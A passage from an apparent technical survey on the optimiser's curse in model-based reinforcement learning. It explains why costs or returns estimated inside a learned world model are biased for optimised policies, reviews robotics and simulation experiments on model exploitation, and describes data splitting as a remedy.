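Occupancy matters because engineers train and test a model on logged states, while the identity weights the model's errors by how often the new policy visits each state. If the model underestimates the cost by 0.2 in a region that makes up 0.1% of the log, this adds only 0.0002 to its average error on the log. But when γ = 0.99, a policy that spends 30% of its time in that region has a gap of 100 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 6.

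A good prediction score may therefore be a poor guide to how useful a model is for planning. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three checkpoints of a world model on the TwoRoom task. The checkpoint with the lowest one-step prediction error was the worst of the three for long-horizon planning. The checkpoints also differed in how much history they took as input, so the comparison doesn't establish why.

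The continuation cost depends on what the policy does after something goes wrong. If the corridor robot stops after the first scrape, its continuation cost after a slip is 1 instead of 100, and the gap falls from 33.1 to 0.33, although the model's mistake about the slip is the same. But both versions of the policy have an in-model cost of 0, because the wheel never slips in the model. Imagined rollouts therefore never include a crooked wheel, and if the optimiser uses only those rollouts, nothing in training pushes the policy towards stopping.

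### Sampling error in a log of twenty shortcuts

One-step errors have three main sources. *Sampling error* comes from finite data and would differ in a fresh sample. *Misspecification* comes from wrong assumptions or an unsuitable form of model, and more data does not remove it. A *coverage gap* is a region of states and actions with little or no data, where the model has to extrapolate.

Sampling error alone can produce a large underestimate. Suppose a delivery robot makes ten trips in a run and can use any of 20 shortcuts. Every shortcut has a true collision chance of 0.2. A collision costs 1 and does not stop the robot, and there is no discounting. The log contains five tries of each shortcut, and the model predicts each shortcut's collision rate in the log.

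A given shortcut shows no collisions in its five tries with probability 0.8⁵ = 0.33. The probability that at least one of the 20 looks free of collisions is

1 − (1 − 0.33)²⁰ ≈ 0.9996,

and on average six or seven do. The optimiser sends the robot through one of these on all ten trips. The policy's in-model cost is 10 × 0 = 0, while its true expected cost is 10 × 0.2 = 2 collisions.

The model is roughly right overall. The log contains 100 tries and on average 20 collisions, so the predicted rates average 0.2 across the shortcuts. If the engineer had chosen shortcut 7 before anyone collected the log, the in-model cost of using it ten times would average 2 over possible logs, which is correct. The proof that selection makes unbiased estimates too low therefore applies here unchanged.

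As with the reactor, more rollouts would not reveal the mistake, because the fitted model uses the same wrong collision rate in every one. Timor and colleagues show that zero-mean noise in the rewards leaves the direction of policy updates correct on average, and that more rollouts shrink the variance it adds, but their result applies to noise that is drawn afresh each time. Sampling error in the fitted collision rate is a systematic error for the optimiser, so averaging over rollouts cannot remove it.

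In a sequential model, sampling error can bias the estimate even for a policy fixed in advance. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) point out in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a policy's value is a nonlinear function of the estimated transition probabilities. Unbiased transition estimates therefore do not guarantee an unbiased value estimate.

Suppose the first collision ends the run. The true chance of a collision during ten trips is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.89. With a recorded rate p̂, the model predicts 1 − (1 − p̂)¹⁰, which averages only 0.63 over possible logs of five tries. The average is lower because a recorded rate that is too high can raise the prediction only from 0.89 to 1, while one that is too low can reduce it to 0. The estimate is therefore too low on average even before any selection.

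Model errors can also bias the cost estimate upward. Suppose a stuck robot incurs a cost of 1 per step and has a 50% chance of getting free after each step. With γ = 0.9, its true expected cost is 1.82. A model fitted to two recorded attempts gives an estimate that averages 3.66, because both attempts fail a quarter of the time, and the model then predicts that the robot stays stuck forever.

Yin, Bai and Wang (2020), in *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, study a setting that avoids this problem. They estimate separate transition probabilities for every time step, so no estimate is used twice in the same rollout. For a fixed policy, the in-model value is then unbiased as long as the log contains enough data on every state and action. In the collision example, using a separate estimate for each of the ten trips would make the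 average prediction 0.89.

### Misspecification and coverage gaps

Suppose that the collision chance is 0.1 at low speed and 0.3 at high speed, and that the model has no input for speed. If half the logged trips were fast, the model predicts 0.2 for every trip, even with unlimited data. Ten trips then have an in-model cost of 2 at either speed, but their true cost is 3 if they are fast and 1 if they are slow. An optimiser that gives any weight to saving time chooses the fast trips. The proof for unbiased estimates does not cover this case, because a new log would lead to the same error.

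Selection still favours underestimated costs, and showing this requires no probability at all. Write e(π) = Ĉ(π) − C(π) for the fixed error of each policy, so that a negative value is an underestimate. Let π̂ have the lowest in-model cost, and let π be any policy that is really at least as safe, so that C(π) ≤ C(π̂). Because π̂ has the lowest in-model cost,

C(π̂) + e(π̂) ≤ C(π) + e(π).

Combining the two inequalities gives e(π̂) ≤ e(π). The model therefore underestimates the cost of the chosen policy at least as much as it underestimates the cost of every policy that is equally safe or safer.

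Selection favours policies whose errors are low relative to those of other policies, but those errors can still be positive. Suppose three policies all have a true cost of 12, and the model's errors are +3, +1 and −2. The optimiser picks the policy with the error of −2 and reports a cost of 10. If the model overestimated every cost by a further 4, the optimiser would pick the same policy but report 14, which is too high. In both cases, the chosen policy's error is about 2.7 below the average error. Whether the final estimate is too low also depends on that average, which can be positive or negative.

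In Ariq and Ahmad's experiments, the learned model overestimated some returns and underestimated others. They trained 45 policies for each of two simulated movement tasks and then scored them in the model. The policies had not been optimised in that model, and the "real" environment was itself a physics simulator. On the walking task, real returns ranged from 24.0 to 171.0 and in-model returns from 25.4 to 136.5, so the model underestimated the best policy by at least 34.5 and overestimated the worst by at least 1.4. If the model tends to underestimate the return of good policies, that tendency works against the optimistic effect of selection.

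Where the training data has gaps, the model's predictions come from a default or from extrapolation. Suppose the robot has never tried a 21st shortcut. In the simple count-based models that Luo and colleagues describe, an untried action receives the lowest possible reward and an equal chance of leading to each state. Yin and colleagues set both its reward and its transition probabilities to zero. Zero is the most cautious default for a reward that runs from 0 to 1 but the most optimistic default for a cost, so an engineer who copied the same rule to the cost function would make every untried action appear to have zero cost.

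The exploration algorithm R-MAX, which Luo and colleagues also describe, deliberately assigns the highest possible reward to actions with too little data, so that the policy tries them and new data can correct the model. A policy trained offline may favor untried actions in the same way, but nobody collects data to correct the model before estimating the policy's cost.

A neural network has no explicit default and extrapolates from the data it has. Its predictions in a gap may differ between training runs, but there is no reason for the errors to average to zero. The proof for unbiased estimates therefore does not apply to coverage gaps either. The argument from fixed errors does, because it holds for any single fitted model, whatever the source of its errors. Collecting more data with the same cautious driver would reduce the sampling error but would not fill the gap.

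### What makes the bias larger

In the shortcut example, the bias can be calculated exactly. Here the optimiser uses the shortcut with the lowest recorded collision rate on every trip, and collisions do not end the run:

| Shortcuts to choose from | Logged tries of each | Trips per run | Average in-model cost | True cost | Optimistic bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 2.00 | 2 | 0.00 |
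| 2 | 5 | 10 | 1.05 | 2 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 0.28 | 2 | 1.72 |
| 20 | 5 | 10 | 0.00 | 2 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 0.52 | 2 | 1.48 |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 1.28 | 2 | 0.72 |
| 20 | 5 | 50 | 0.00 | 10 | 10.00 |

More shortcuts and longer runs increase the bias, while more data reduces it. Even with 100 tries of each shortcut, the in-model cost is more than a third too low. The first four rows also show that a longer search increases the bias. If an optimiser checks the shortcuts one at a time and keeps the one with the lowest predicted cost, the bias rises from 0 after the first shortcut to 2 after the twentieth.

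Jiang and colleagues found that a longer planning horizon has a similar effect to a larger number of policies. They used one discount factor to choose the policy and another, fixed at 0.99, to judge it. If the planning discount is zero, the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and no error in the transition model can change its choice. As the discount rises, predicted transitions matter more, and more policies become optimal under some possible transition model. With ten states and two actions, their theorem implies that this number grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 deterministic policies.

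They then fitted models to 2, 5, 10 or 20 samples of each state and action in randomly generated problems. For each planning discount, they evaluated the resulting policy both in the fitted model and in the real problem. As the planning discount rose and the policies became more far-sighted, their value in the model kept improving, but their real value improved at first and then fell. With more data, the best planning discount moved closer to 0.99.

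Their theoretical bound on the loss from planning in an estimated model has the same shape. With rewards between 0 and R, n samples of each state and action, and a planning discount γ no higher than the true discount γ₀, the loss is at most

R(γ₀ − γ)/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²)·√( ln(2SAK/δ)/(2n) )

with probability at least 1 − δ. S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and K is the number of policies that could be optimal at the planning discount. A short horizon makes the left-hand term large because the planner ignores later rewards. A long horizon makes the right-hand term large because the planner relies more on the estimated transitions.

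Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) call the general problem *planner overfitting* in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They repeated the experiment and found the same pattern with only 5 to 50 short trajectories. But according to the bound they evaluated for this kind of problem, a planner with fewer than about 50,000 samples should ignore the future entirely. The theory therefore explains the direction of the effect but is a poor guide to which horizon to use.

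A shorter planning horizon works better with less data only because the model is less accurate. When *POMRL* (Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues, 2022) mixed good prior knowledge into the model without changing the number of samples, the best planning horizon became longer and the loss fell.

Long planning horizons can also hurt performance when a planner uses a learned model but replans from a real observation at every step. *HaM-World* (2026) tested such a planner and found that the best horizon was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks. At 20 steps, performance on three of them was 8.8% to 85.8% lower than at the planner's usual horizon of 6. A policy evaluated entirely in the learned model has no real observations to correct the model's predictions, so errors have more opportunity to build up.

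A theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) limits how badly a model can misrank policies, given its accuracy and the horizon. Let η be the largest share of probability that the model places on the wrong next states, for any state and action, and let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. If the effective horizon is at most 1 + 1/√η, no policy can beat another by more than 1 in the model while losing to it by more than 1 in reality. An error of 1% allows 11 steps. For 101 steps, the guarantee requires an error of at most 0.01%, so a horizon about ten times as long needs a model 100 times as accurate. Smaller reversals are practically unavoidable. If the policy class allows small changes in the action probabilities in every direction, a model whose ranking of policies differs at all from the true ranking must reverse the order of some pair, except in the trivial case where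 all policies are equal.

A richer policy class can cause overfitting even when the log is large. Arumugam and colleagues collected 40,000 episodes of a simulated lunar landing task, fitted a small neural network as the model, and trained policy networks of different sizes inside it. Larger policy networks kept performing better in the model, but beyond about 250 hidden units they performed worse in the actual task. Episodes had up to 200 steps, so the log was large for a task with eight state variables. Misspecification or poor coverage may therefore have mattered more than sampling error, but the experiment did not separate these causes.

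More optimisation steps do not always raise the predicted return. Ariq and Ahmad trained ten policies per task for 500 more steps inside a frozen model. On the two tasks, real returns fell by an average of 22.4 and 28.5, while predicted returns fell by only 4.6 and 17.5. The predictions therefore became more optimistic relative to real returns, by about 18 and 11 points. One policy's real return dropped from 328.8 to 150.0 while its predicted return rose slightly, from 371.6 to 372.9.

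Arumugam and colleagues also prove a general bound on how much worse the policy chosen in the model can be than the best possible policy. The bound is the loss from restricting the policy class plus twice the largest model error for any policy in the class. Enlarging the class can only reduce the first term and increase the second.

### When the error is small for every policy

If the largest error over the whole policy class is small, evaluation in the training model is safe. Suppose that, with probability at least 95%,

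|Ĉ(π) − C(π)| ≤ ε for every policy π in the class at once.

The inequality then holds for whichever policy the optimiser chooses, however it used the data. This property is called *uniform convergence*, and it requires no data splitting. Selection may still make the estimate too low, but by no more than ε. An engineer who accepts only policies with Ĉ(π) ≤ d − ε can therefore be 95% confident that the accepted policy meets the limit d.

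A guarantee for each policy separately is much weaker than one for all policies at once. With five logged tries per shortcut, a given shortcut has at least one recorded collision with probability 0.67, but the probability that all 20 shortcuts do is 0.0004.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the amount of data needed for a uniform guarantee over the shortcuts. The probability that a rate recorded from n tries is off by more than 0.05 is at most 2·exp(−2n × 0.05²). Summing this bound over 20 shortcuts and requiring a total of at most 5% gives n ≥ 1,337 tries of each. With at least 95% probability, the estimated cost of ten trips is then within 0.5 of the truth for every policy, including policies that switch between shortcuts. With 20,000 shortcuts, the requirement only about doubles, to 2,719 tries of each. A uniform guarantee can therefore cover a very large policy class if the log contains enough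 tries of everything the policies might do.

Yin and colleagues extended this reasoning to sequential problems with finitely many states and actions. Let H be the number of steps in an episode, and let p be the smallest probability with which the logging policy reaches any of its state-action pairs at a given step. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they found that the number of logged episodes needed for an error of ε is on the order of

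- H²/(pε²) for one policy fixed in advance
- H³/(pε²) for all policies whose in-model values are close enough to the best
- H³S/(pε²) for all deterministic policies, where S is the number of states
- H⁴S/(pε²) for all policies.

The result for near-best policies is the most useful here, because a successful optimiser produces such a policy. Evaluating it in the model it was trained in requires about H times as much data as evaluating a policy fixed in advance. Yin and colleagues also prove that any method needs at least about H³/(pε²) episodes to guarantee an error of at most ε for all deterministic policies at once.

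These guarantees depend on conditions that large neural models rarely meet. The logging policy must explore every state that any policy could reach, which is more than learning a good policy requires. Camera images and continuous measurements almost never repeat exactly, so most state-action pairs appear once in the log or not at all. This puts p close to zero in the formulas, and the required number of episodes grows without limit as p shrinks. Coverage is especially hard to get for dangerous actions, because careful operators avoid them, yet the model must predict their costs.

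The theory also assumes that the model can represent the real transition probabilities. A table of counts can do this for any problem with finitely many states, as long as the recorded state contains everything that affects the next state. A neural network may be misspecified, and more data does not remove the resulting error. Researchers lack a general way to measure how rich a policy class is in reinforcement learning, and Yin and colleagues say a natural measure is still "elusive".

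Another version of the simulation lemma, also in Luo and colleagues' survey, replaces the worst-case model error with the average error on logged data, which engineers can estimate. But it requires the new policy to stay close to the one that produced the log, which some training methods enforce with penalties. This requirement is very strict over long horizons. Suppose costs lie between 0 and 1 per step, γ = 0.99, and the old policy turns left 50% of the time while the new one does so 50.7% of the time. Even with a perfect model, the lemma's bound on the error in the estimated cost is about 280, although the total cost cannot exceed 100. The actual error may be far smaller, but the bound is too loose to guarantee that the policy meets a cost limit.

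## How large is the bias in practice, and does it always appear?

In some published comparisons, policies score almost the same in the learned model as in reality. At the other extreme, an agent scores near the maximum in the model and worse than random play in the real game. Much of this variation is unrelated to selection. A learned model can also overrate policies that weren't optimised in it, so an experiment has to test both kinds of policy to measure how much the optimisation added to the gap.

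### What an experiment has to compare

The optimizer's curse predicts a positive exploitability gap, with in-model reward above real reward, but a model that overestimates every policy's reward also produces one. In the first reactor example, the in-model cost was 0.08 too low for both the three new policies and the existing controller. Nobody had optimised that controller in the model, so optimisation added nothing to the error.

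The useful quantity is the extra gap. Let π₀ be a policy that nobody optimised in the model, usually the starting policy, and let π̂ be the optimised one. Then

extra gap = [Ĵ(π̂) − J(π̂)] − [Ĵ(π₀) − J(π₀)]

= [Ĵ(π̂) − Ĵ(π₀)] − [J(π̂) − J(π₀)].

The second line is the improvement that the model predicts minus the improvement that really happens. For costs the signs are reversed.

This comparison can still mislead if the model's error depends on how good a policy is. Suppose a model overrates weak policies by 10 percentage points and rates strong ones correctly. Turning a weak policy into a strong one would then shrink the gap between its score in the model and its real score by 10 points, which could hide 10 points of exploitation. A better control is a policy of the same real quality that was trained outside the model, for instance in the real environment.

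The extra gap is also noisy because it combines four measured averages. A success rate near 70% has a standard error of about 2.6 points after 300 trials. With four such rates from independent trials, the standard error of the extra gap is about 5.3 points, so an experiment of this size could easily miss a bias of 5 points.

### Early results from a video game and a hopping robot

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent for a game in which the player dodges fireballs. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. The agent learned entirely inside a neural network that predicted the game, and then played the real game. A setting called the temperature controlled how random the network's predictions were.

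| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

A policy that moved at random scored 210 in the real game, slightly more than the agent trained at the lowest temperature. But the gap of almost 1,900 steps between that agent's scores in the learned and real games is poor evidence of the optimizer's curse. At that temperature, the monsters in the learned game failed to shoot no matter what the player did, so almost any policy would have scored near the maximum. The gap is ordinary model error, and a random policy would have had a similar one.

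Ha and Schmidhuber also saw agents exploit the learned model. Some found ways of moving that kept the monsters from shooting, and even made fireballs disappear as they formed. Here the false prediction depended on the agent's behaviour, so optimisation could favour the behaviour that produced it. Raising the temperature made these exploits less reliable. At 1.15 the learned game was harder than the real one, and the in-model score was 174 below the real score. Nobody could have picked that temperature from the in-model scores alone, because they fall steadily as the temperature rises.

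A year later, Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, reported a contrary result for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They compared the returns of the same policies in their learned model and in the actual task, and found little sign of exploitation. Their training method left little room for it, because each imagined rollout started from a state the robot had visited and lasted at most 15 steps, and they kept refitting the model with new data from the task. Their result therefore concerns a continually updated model, whereas a safety audit in the training model usually uses a frozen one.

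### Errors for policies that nobody optimised in the model

Several robotics groups have since measured how far a learned model misjudges policies trained elsewhere. In *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested a video model on eight versions of a vision-language-action policy, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. The physics simulator LIBERO stood in for reality, and the policies' success rates there ranged from 29.3% to 85.0%. When the policies started from the same 300 initial states in PrimeSim, its estimates of those rates were off by 2.8 percentage points on average and by at most 7.0, and it ranked all eight policies correctly.

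A second video model in the same test, also fine-tuned on LIBERO data, was off by 8.3 points on average. It underestimated the three strongest policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points.

Liu and colleagues found errors in the opposite direction when they compared success rates in LIBERO with those in video models. They tested Ctrl-World, a published model, and their own model before and after a training step that aligned its predictions with the recorded outcomes of actions. Both Ctrl-World and the unaligned model overestimated success, most of all for weak policies. One policy turned on a stove in 42% of LIBERO trials, while the unaligned model estimated 58%, Ctrl-World 54% and the aligned model 50%. Liu and colleagues point out that demonstrations mostly show successful attempts, so a model has few examples of what follows a mistake.

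They then kept one policy fixed and moved only the bowl that it had to pick up. Each row below covers 25 starting positions:

| Task | Bowl position | Success in LIBERO | Unaligned model | Aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | within the training range | 68% | 60% | 64% |
| 1 | outside the training range | 0% | 36% | 4% |
| 2 | within the training range | 84% | 100% | 92% |
| 2 | outside the training range | 68% | 88% | 76% |

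In the second row, the policy failed every time, but the unaligned model predicted success in 36% of attempts. That error is larger than many people would expect from exploitation, but it arose without any optimisation in the model, because the bowl had moved to a position that the training data didn't cover. An engineer who saw the same overestimate for an optimised policy, and had no unoptimised baseline to compare it with, could easily blame the optimiser.

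*WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (Jain, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared policies' success on a real robot arm with their imagined success in two pretrained models, Ctrl-World and the researchers' own model, WEAVER. The comparison covered five tasks, with 20 trials per task, and people judged whether the imagined videos showed a success. Both models tended to underestimate the policies' success rates. Fine-tuning WEAVER on 250 recordings of the same five tasks reduced its typical error from 0.36 to 0.19, on a scale where success rates run from 0 to 1. Part of the underestimate may come from the test method, because the researchers replayed recorded actions in the model, so the robot could not react if the model placed an object slightly out of reach.

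Ctrl-World therefore overestimated success in one laboratory and underestimated it in another. The two groups used different tasks, training data and ways of judging success, any of which could have reversed the direction of the bias. Because a learned model's bias is not fixed, engineers cannot correct for it by subtracting the same amount every time.

### Policies optimised inside the model

Exploitation is easy to find in single rollouts. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *WoVR*, show a robot that grasps an object in the imagined video but misses it in reality. They also found that during training, success in the model could keep rising while success in LIBERO lagged behind. They then ran the improved policy in LIBERO, retrained the model on the new recordings, and continued training. After this update, the two success rates agreed more closely.

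The optimizer's curse predicts a gap that grows during training, and the gap at the start of training serves as the baseline. Jiang and colleagues plotted the two curves but didn't quantify the gap. The curves also don't measure quite the same thing, because some imagined rollouts began partway through the task, near points where the policy often failed.

Their comparison of training data says more about the cause. They gave the model different sets of recordings and measured the final policy's success on two groups of LIBERO tasks:

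| Recordings used to train the model | Average success of the final policy |
|---|---|
| 1,500 from the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the starting policy and 1,000 from the improved policy | 82.5% |

A thousand more recordings of the old behaviour added 1.7 points, while a thousand recordings of the new behaviour added 6.7. If sampling error had been the main problem, the two additions should have helped about equally. This suggests that the policy had moved into situations that the original data did not cover. The evidence is indirect because the table reports the policies' performance, not the error in the model's estimates.

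The same limitation applies to most reports of successful training in imagination. *WoVR+* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to longer tasks by starting imagined rollouts at the beginning of each stage, and raised a robot's success rate at packaging a phone from 30% to 75%. This is a large real improvement, but it doesn't show how biased the model's estimate was, because the model could have predicted 75% or 95% success.

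Davies and colleagues did publish all four numbers needed for the extra gap. They trained one policy for 200 steps of reinforcement learning entirely inside PrimeSim and used LIBERO only to test the result:

| | Before training | After training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in LIBERO | 61.7% | 73.2% | 11.5 points |
| Success in PrimeSim | 60.1% | 71.9% | 11.8 points |

The model underestimated the policy's value by 1.6 points before training and by 1.3 points afterwards. The 0.3-point change is far too small to distinguish from zero. In this experiment, an engineer could have trusted the in-model estimate for the optimised policy, which was slightly too low.

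This result is a poor basis for generalising. Davies and colleagues deliberately kept the training short, so the optimiser had limited opportunity to find the model's errors. They also reported only one training run, in a model that had already proved accurate for fixed policies. If each rate came from about 300 independent trials, the numbers would be compatible with a true extra gap of several points.

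Liu and colleagues looked for exploitation in another way. At three points during training, they took 512 imagined rollouts, replayed the same actions in LIBERO from the same starting states, and checked whether the reward that the policy had received matched the real outcome. They scored the agreement with macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives successes and failures equal weight:

| Round of training | Unaligned model | Ctrl-World | Aligned model |
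|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.4% | 64.5% | 70.0% |
| 25 | 68.4% | 69.4% | 73.2% |
| 50 | 80.3% | 80.5% | 86.2% |

Agreement rose in all three models, whereas it should have fallen if the policies had increasingly relied on the models' errors. The test covers only one task and one training run per model, but it is evidence that optimisation does not always drive a policy towards situations where its model is wrong. As a policy becomes more competent, it may also get into fewer of the half-failed situations that a video model predicts badly.

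However, the model's estimates can become more optimistic even as agreement rises, because macro-F1 ignores the direction of the errors. Suppose that 50 of 100 rollouts actually succeed. At first the model misclassifies 10 failures as successes and 10 successes as failures, so its estimated success rate of 50% is correct and macro-F1 is 80%. Later it classifies every success correctly but misclassifies 12 failures as successes. Macro-F1 rises to 88%, but the estimated success rate is now 12 points too high. An engineer cannot determine from the published scores which of these situations applied.

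### When the scorer makes the mistake

A video model only produces images, so something else, usually a second neural network, has to determine whether a rollout succeeded. A policy can exploit the second network's errors even if every predicted image is correct.

Liu and colleagues tested their scorer on 500 real LIBERO videos, so errors in predicted images could not affect the result. The scorer missed 8 of 276 successes and counted 24 of 224 failures as successes. It therefore estimated a success rate of 58.4%, when the true rate was 55.2%.

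With these error rates, the estimate for a policy with true success rate s is

estimate = 0.971·s + 0.107·(1 − s).

The scorer's errors alone raise the estimate for a policy that succeeds 20% of the time to 28%, and lower the estimate for one that succeeds 95% of the time to 93%. Its two kinds of error, counting failures as successes and successes as failures, cancel at a true success rate of about 79%, so it overrates policies below that rate and slightly underrates those above it. This part of the overestimate shrinks as training improves a policy, so comparing the total overestimate before and after training can hide the policy's exploitation of other errors.

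The formula assumes that the scorer accepts the same share of failures from every policy, and optimisation can break that assumption. In this test, about one failure in nine earned the full reward. If one kind of failure, such as a bowl that comes to rest beside the plate, earns it more often, training will reward the policy for producing that failure.

The rule for scoring a whole rollout can also involve selection. In PrimeSim, a rollout counts as a success if the scorer accepts any one of its frames. If the scorer wrongly accepts one frame in a thousand, independently, a failed rollout of 200 frames has a 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or 18%, chance of being counted as a success. Neighbouring frames look alike, so real errors are far from independent and the true figure would usually be lower. Liu and colleagues average the two highest-scoring video segments of each rollout, which also favours overestimates,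 but they set the threshold for success using complete recordings with known outcomes. This offsets the effect for videos like those recordings, but may not for the videos that an optimised policy produces.

### Five hundred more steps in a frozen model

The frozen-model test by Ariq and Ahmad is the hardest result to fit into the simple account, in which optimisation raises predicted returns while real returns lag behind. On average, the additional training lowered predicted returns on both tasks, but lowered real returns more. The gap between the two grew by about 18 on the running task and 11 on the walking task.

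Ariq and Ahmad call this a "model-blind collapse" and do not count it as evidence of systematic upward exploitation. The distinction matters in practice because an engineer watching the average in-model return during this training would have seen it get worse and would probably have stopped.

The averages hide large differences between policies. On the running task, one policy's real return fell from 328.8 to 150.0 while its predicted return rose slightly. That drop accounts for about 80% of the combined real loss of all ten policies. If the reported averages are on the same scale as these returns, the other nine policies lost an average of about 5.1 in reality and 5.2 in the model, so the whole extra gap on this task came from a single policy.

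On the walking task, part of the extra gap may come from the model understating differences between policies. Across the 45 policies in the wider study, real returns on this task spanned 147 points and predicted returns only 111. A model that shrinks all differences in that proportion would turn a real drop of 28.5 into a predicted drop of about 21.5. This would widen the gap by 7 without any exploitation, compared with the 11 that Ariq and Ahmad measured. The calculation is rough because it relies on the extremes of both ranges, but it shows why a widening gap alone does not prove that an optimiser exploited the model's errors.

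The result does not contradict the general inequality for unbiased estimates, whose proof assumes that the optimiser finds the policy with the best in-model score. These searches ended, on average, at policies with worse in-model scores than the ones they started from. A gradient step follows an approximation to the in-model return, and enough steps along a poor approximation can make a policy worse both in the model and in reality. The experiment does not establish whether this happened. A useful control would be to change each policy at random by a similar amount and measure both returns again. If the in-model return understated that damage by as much, the problem would be that the model overrates bad policies in general.

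Selection can also introduce bias when someone decides which policies to keep. Ariq and Ahmad report that the model reversed the true order in 30% of cases on the running task and 20% on the walking task. An engineer who keeps a retrained policy only if its in-model return has improved would discard most of the policies that got worse in both the model and the true environment, but would keep the one whose true return fell from 328.8 to 150.0. The accepted policies could therefore show a strong optimistic bias even though the average search showed no increase in predicted return.

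### Larger pools of candidates

In another experiment, Ariq and Ahmad left the policies alone and varied only how many the model had to choose from. They drew random pools of 8, 16 or 32 from the 45 policies for each task, picked the one with the highest predicted return, and measured how far its real return fell short of the best in the pool. They repeated this for 200 pools of each size:

| Task | Shortfall with 8 candidates | Shortfall with 32 candidates |
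|---|---|---|
| Running | 0.0011 | 0.0001 |
| Walking | 0.0472 | 0.0828 |

These figures are normalised, so they can be compared across tasks. Quadrupling the pool made the choice considerably worse on the walking task, but on the running task the shortfall was tiny at first and became smaller.

How accurately the model ranks policies explains much of the difference. The correlation between its ranking and the real one, where 1 means identical order, was 0.962 for running and 0.800 for walking. When a model already ranks policies almost perfectly, a larger pool mainly provides better policies to choose from.

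The experiment also contains less independent evidence than 200 pools per size would suggest. All the pools for a task are drawn from the same 45 policies and use the same frozen model, so they share the same model errors. The policy with the highest predicted return among all 45 wins every pool that contains it, which is 18% of pools of 8 and 71% of pools of 32. As the pools grow, the average shortfall therefore approaches the shortfall of that one policy, which is near zero if that policy is actually the best. Ariq and Ahmad limit their statistical tests to this fixed set of policies for this reason. On the broader question of whether more candidates make selection worse, the experiment provides roughly two independent cases, one for each task.

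The shortfall also omits the other part of the optimistic bias, the amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the best policy's true return. If all the policies in the pool were equally good, the shortfall would be zero no matter how much the model overestimated the winner. The running task therefore shows only that the policies chosen using the model remained good as the pool grew, not that the model's estimates of their returns remained accurate.

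### Almost no evidence about safety costs

All of these experiments measured reward, return or task success. None compared an optimised policy's cost in the model with its true cost under a separate safety constraint. A designer with a cost limit needs this comparison, but researchers report it even less often than the exploitability gap for rewards, which Yu and colleagues found is almost never reported.

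If a failed task has a cost of 1 and a successful one a cost of 0, a policy's average cost is its failure rate. In the PrimeSim training run, the optimised policy's true failure rate was 26.8% and the model's estimate was 28.1%, so the estimate was too pessimistic. In the test with the moved bowl, the true failure rate on the first task was 100%, but the unaligned model's estimate was 64%.

But safety constraints usually concern much rarer events than failed grasps, so an error that is harmless for a success rate can be too large for a safety estimate. PrimeSim's average error of 2.8 percentage points is small for a policy that succeeds 70% of the time. If the limit on the probability of a dangerous collision is 0.02, the same error (0.028) is larger than the limit, and a model could predict no collisions for a policy that exceeds it. Logs also contain few dangerous events, so there is little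 reason to expect a model to predict them as accurately as ordinary successes.

The check also takes many real trials when the event is rare. Measuring a 2% collision rate with a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 780 trials per policy. Liu and colleagues ran 600 physical trials across three policies and four tasks, with no emergency stops or equipment failures. That is 50 trials for each policy on each task, and 50 trials without an incident are still compatible with a true incident rate of nearly 6%. Their scorer assessed only task success, so there was no predicted incident rate to compare with the real one.

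## Does splitting the data remove the bias?

Splitting the data removes the part of the bias that comes from selection. An engineer optimises the policy on one part of the log and estimates its cost from another part, whose random errors had no influence on the choice of policy. The new estimate can still be far off if the second part is small, and it can still be too low if both parts lead to the same wrong assumption. Splitting also leaves less data for finding a better policy.

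### Two samples and two models

Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, set out the procedure for problems with finitely many states and actions. Written for costs, it has five steps:

1. Randomly divide the log into a *calibration sample* and a *validation sample*.
2. Estimate the transition probabilities and costs from the calibration sample. The result is the training model.
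3. Find the best policy π̂ in the training model and freeze it.
4. Estimate the transition probabilities and costs again, this time from the validation sample alone. The result is the evaluation model.
5. Calculate the cost of π̂ in the evaluation model, and report this figure instead of the one from the training model.

With finitely many states, the last step doesn't need rollouts. Let P̂ be the matrix of estimated transition probabilities under the policy, and let ĉ list its estimated cost per step in each state. The estimated costs from all possible starting states are then

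V̂ = (I − γP̂)⁻¹ ĉ,

where I is the identity matrix.

Mannor and colleagues illustrate the problem with one state and two actions, both with random rewards that average zero. An analyst takes n samples of each action, and the two sample averages are approximately normal with variance 1/n. The higher average has an expected value of 0.56/√n, or 0.11 with 25 samples, so the chosen action looks better than it is. If the analyst then draws 25 new samples of the chosen action, their average has an expected value of zero.

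### Why independence removes the selection effect

Call the calibration sample A and the validation sample B, and suppose that they are independent. Suppose also that the evaluation model would give an unbiased estimate Ĉ_B(π) for any policy fixed in advance. The policy π̂ depends on A but not on B. For any given A, it is therefore just another fixed policy as far as B is concerned:

E[ Ĉ_B(π̂) | A ] = C(π̂).

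Averaging over all possible calibration samples gives

E[Ĉ_B(π̂)] = E[C(π̂)],

so the optimistic bias is zero. It doesn't matter how many policies the optimiser compared, how long it searched or how badly the training model misled it.

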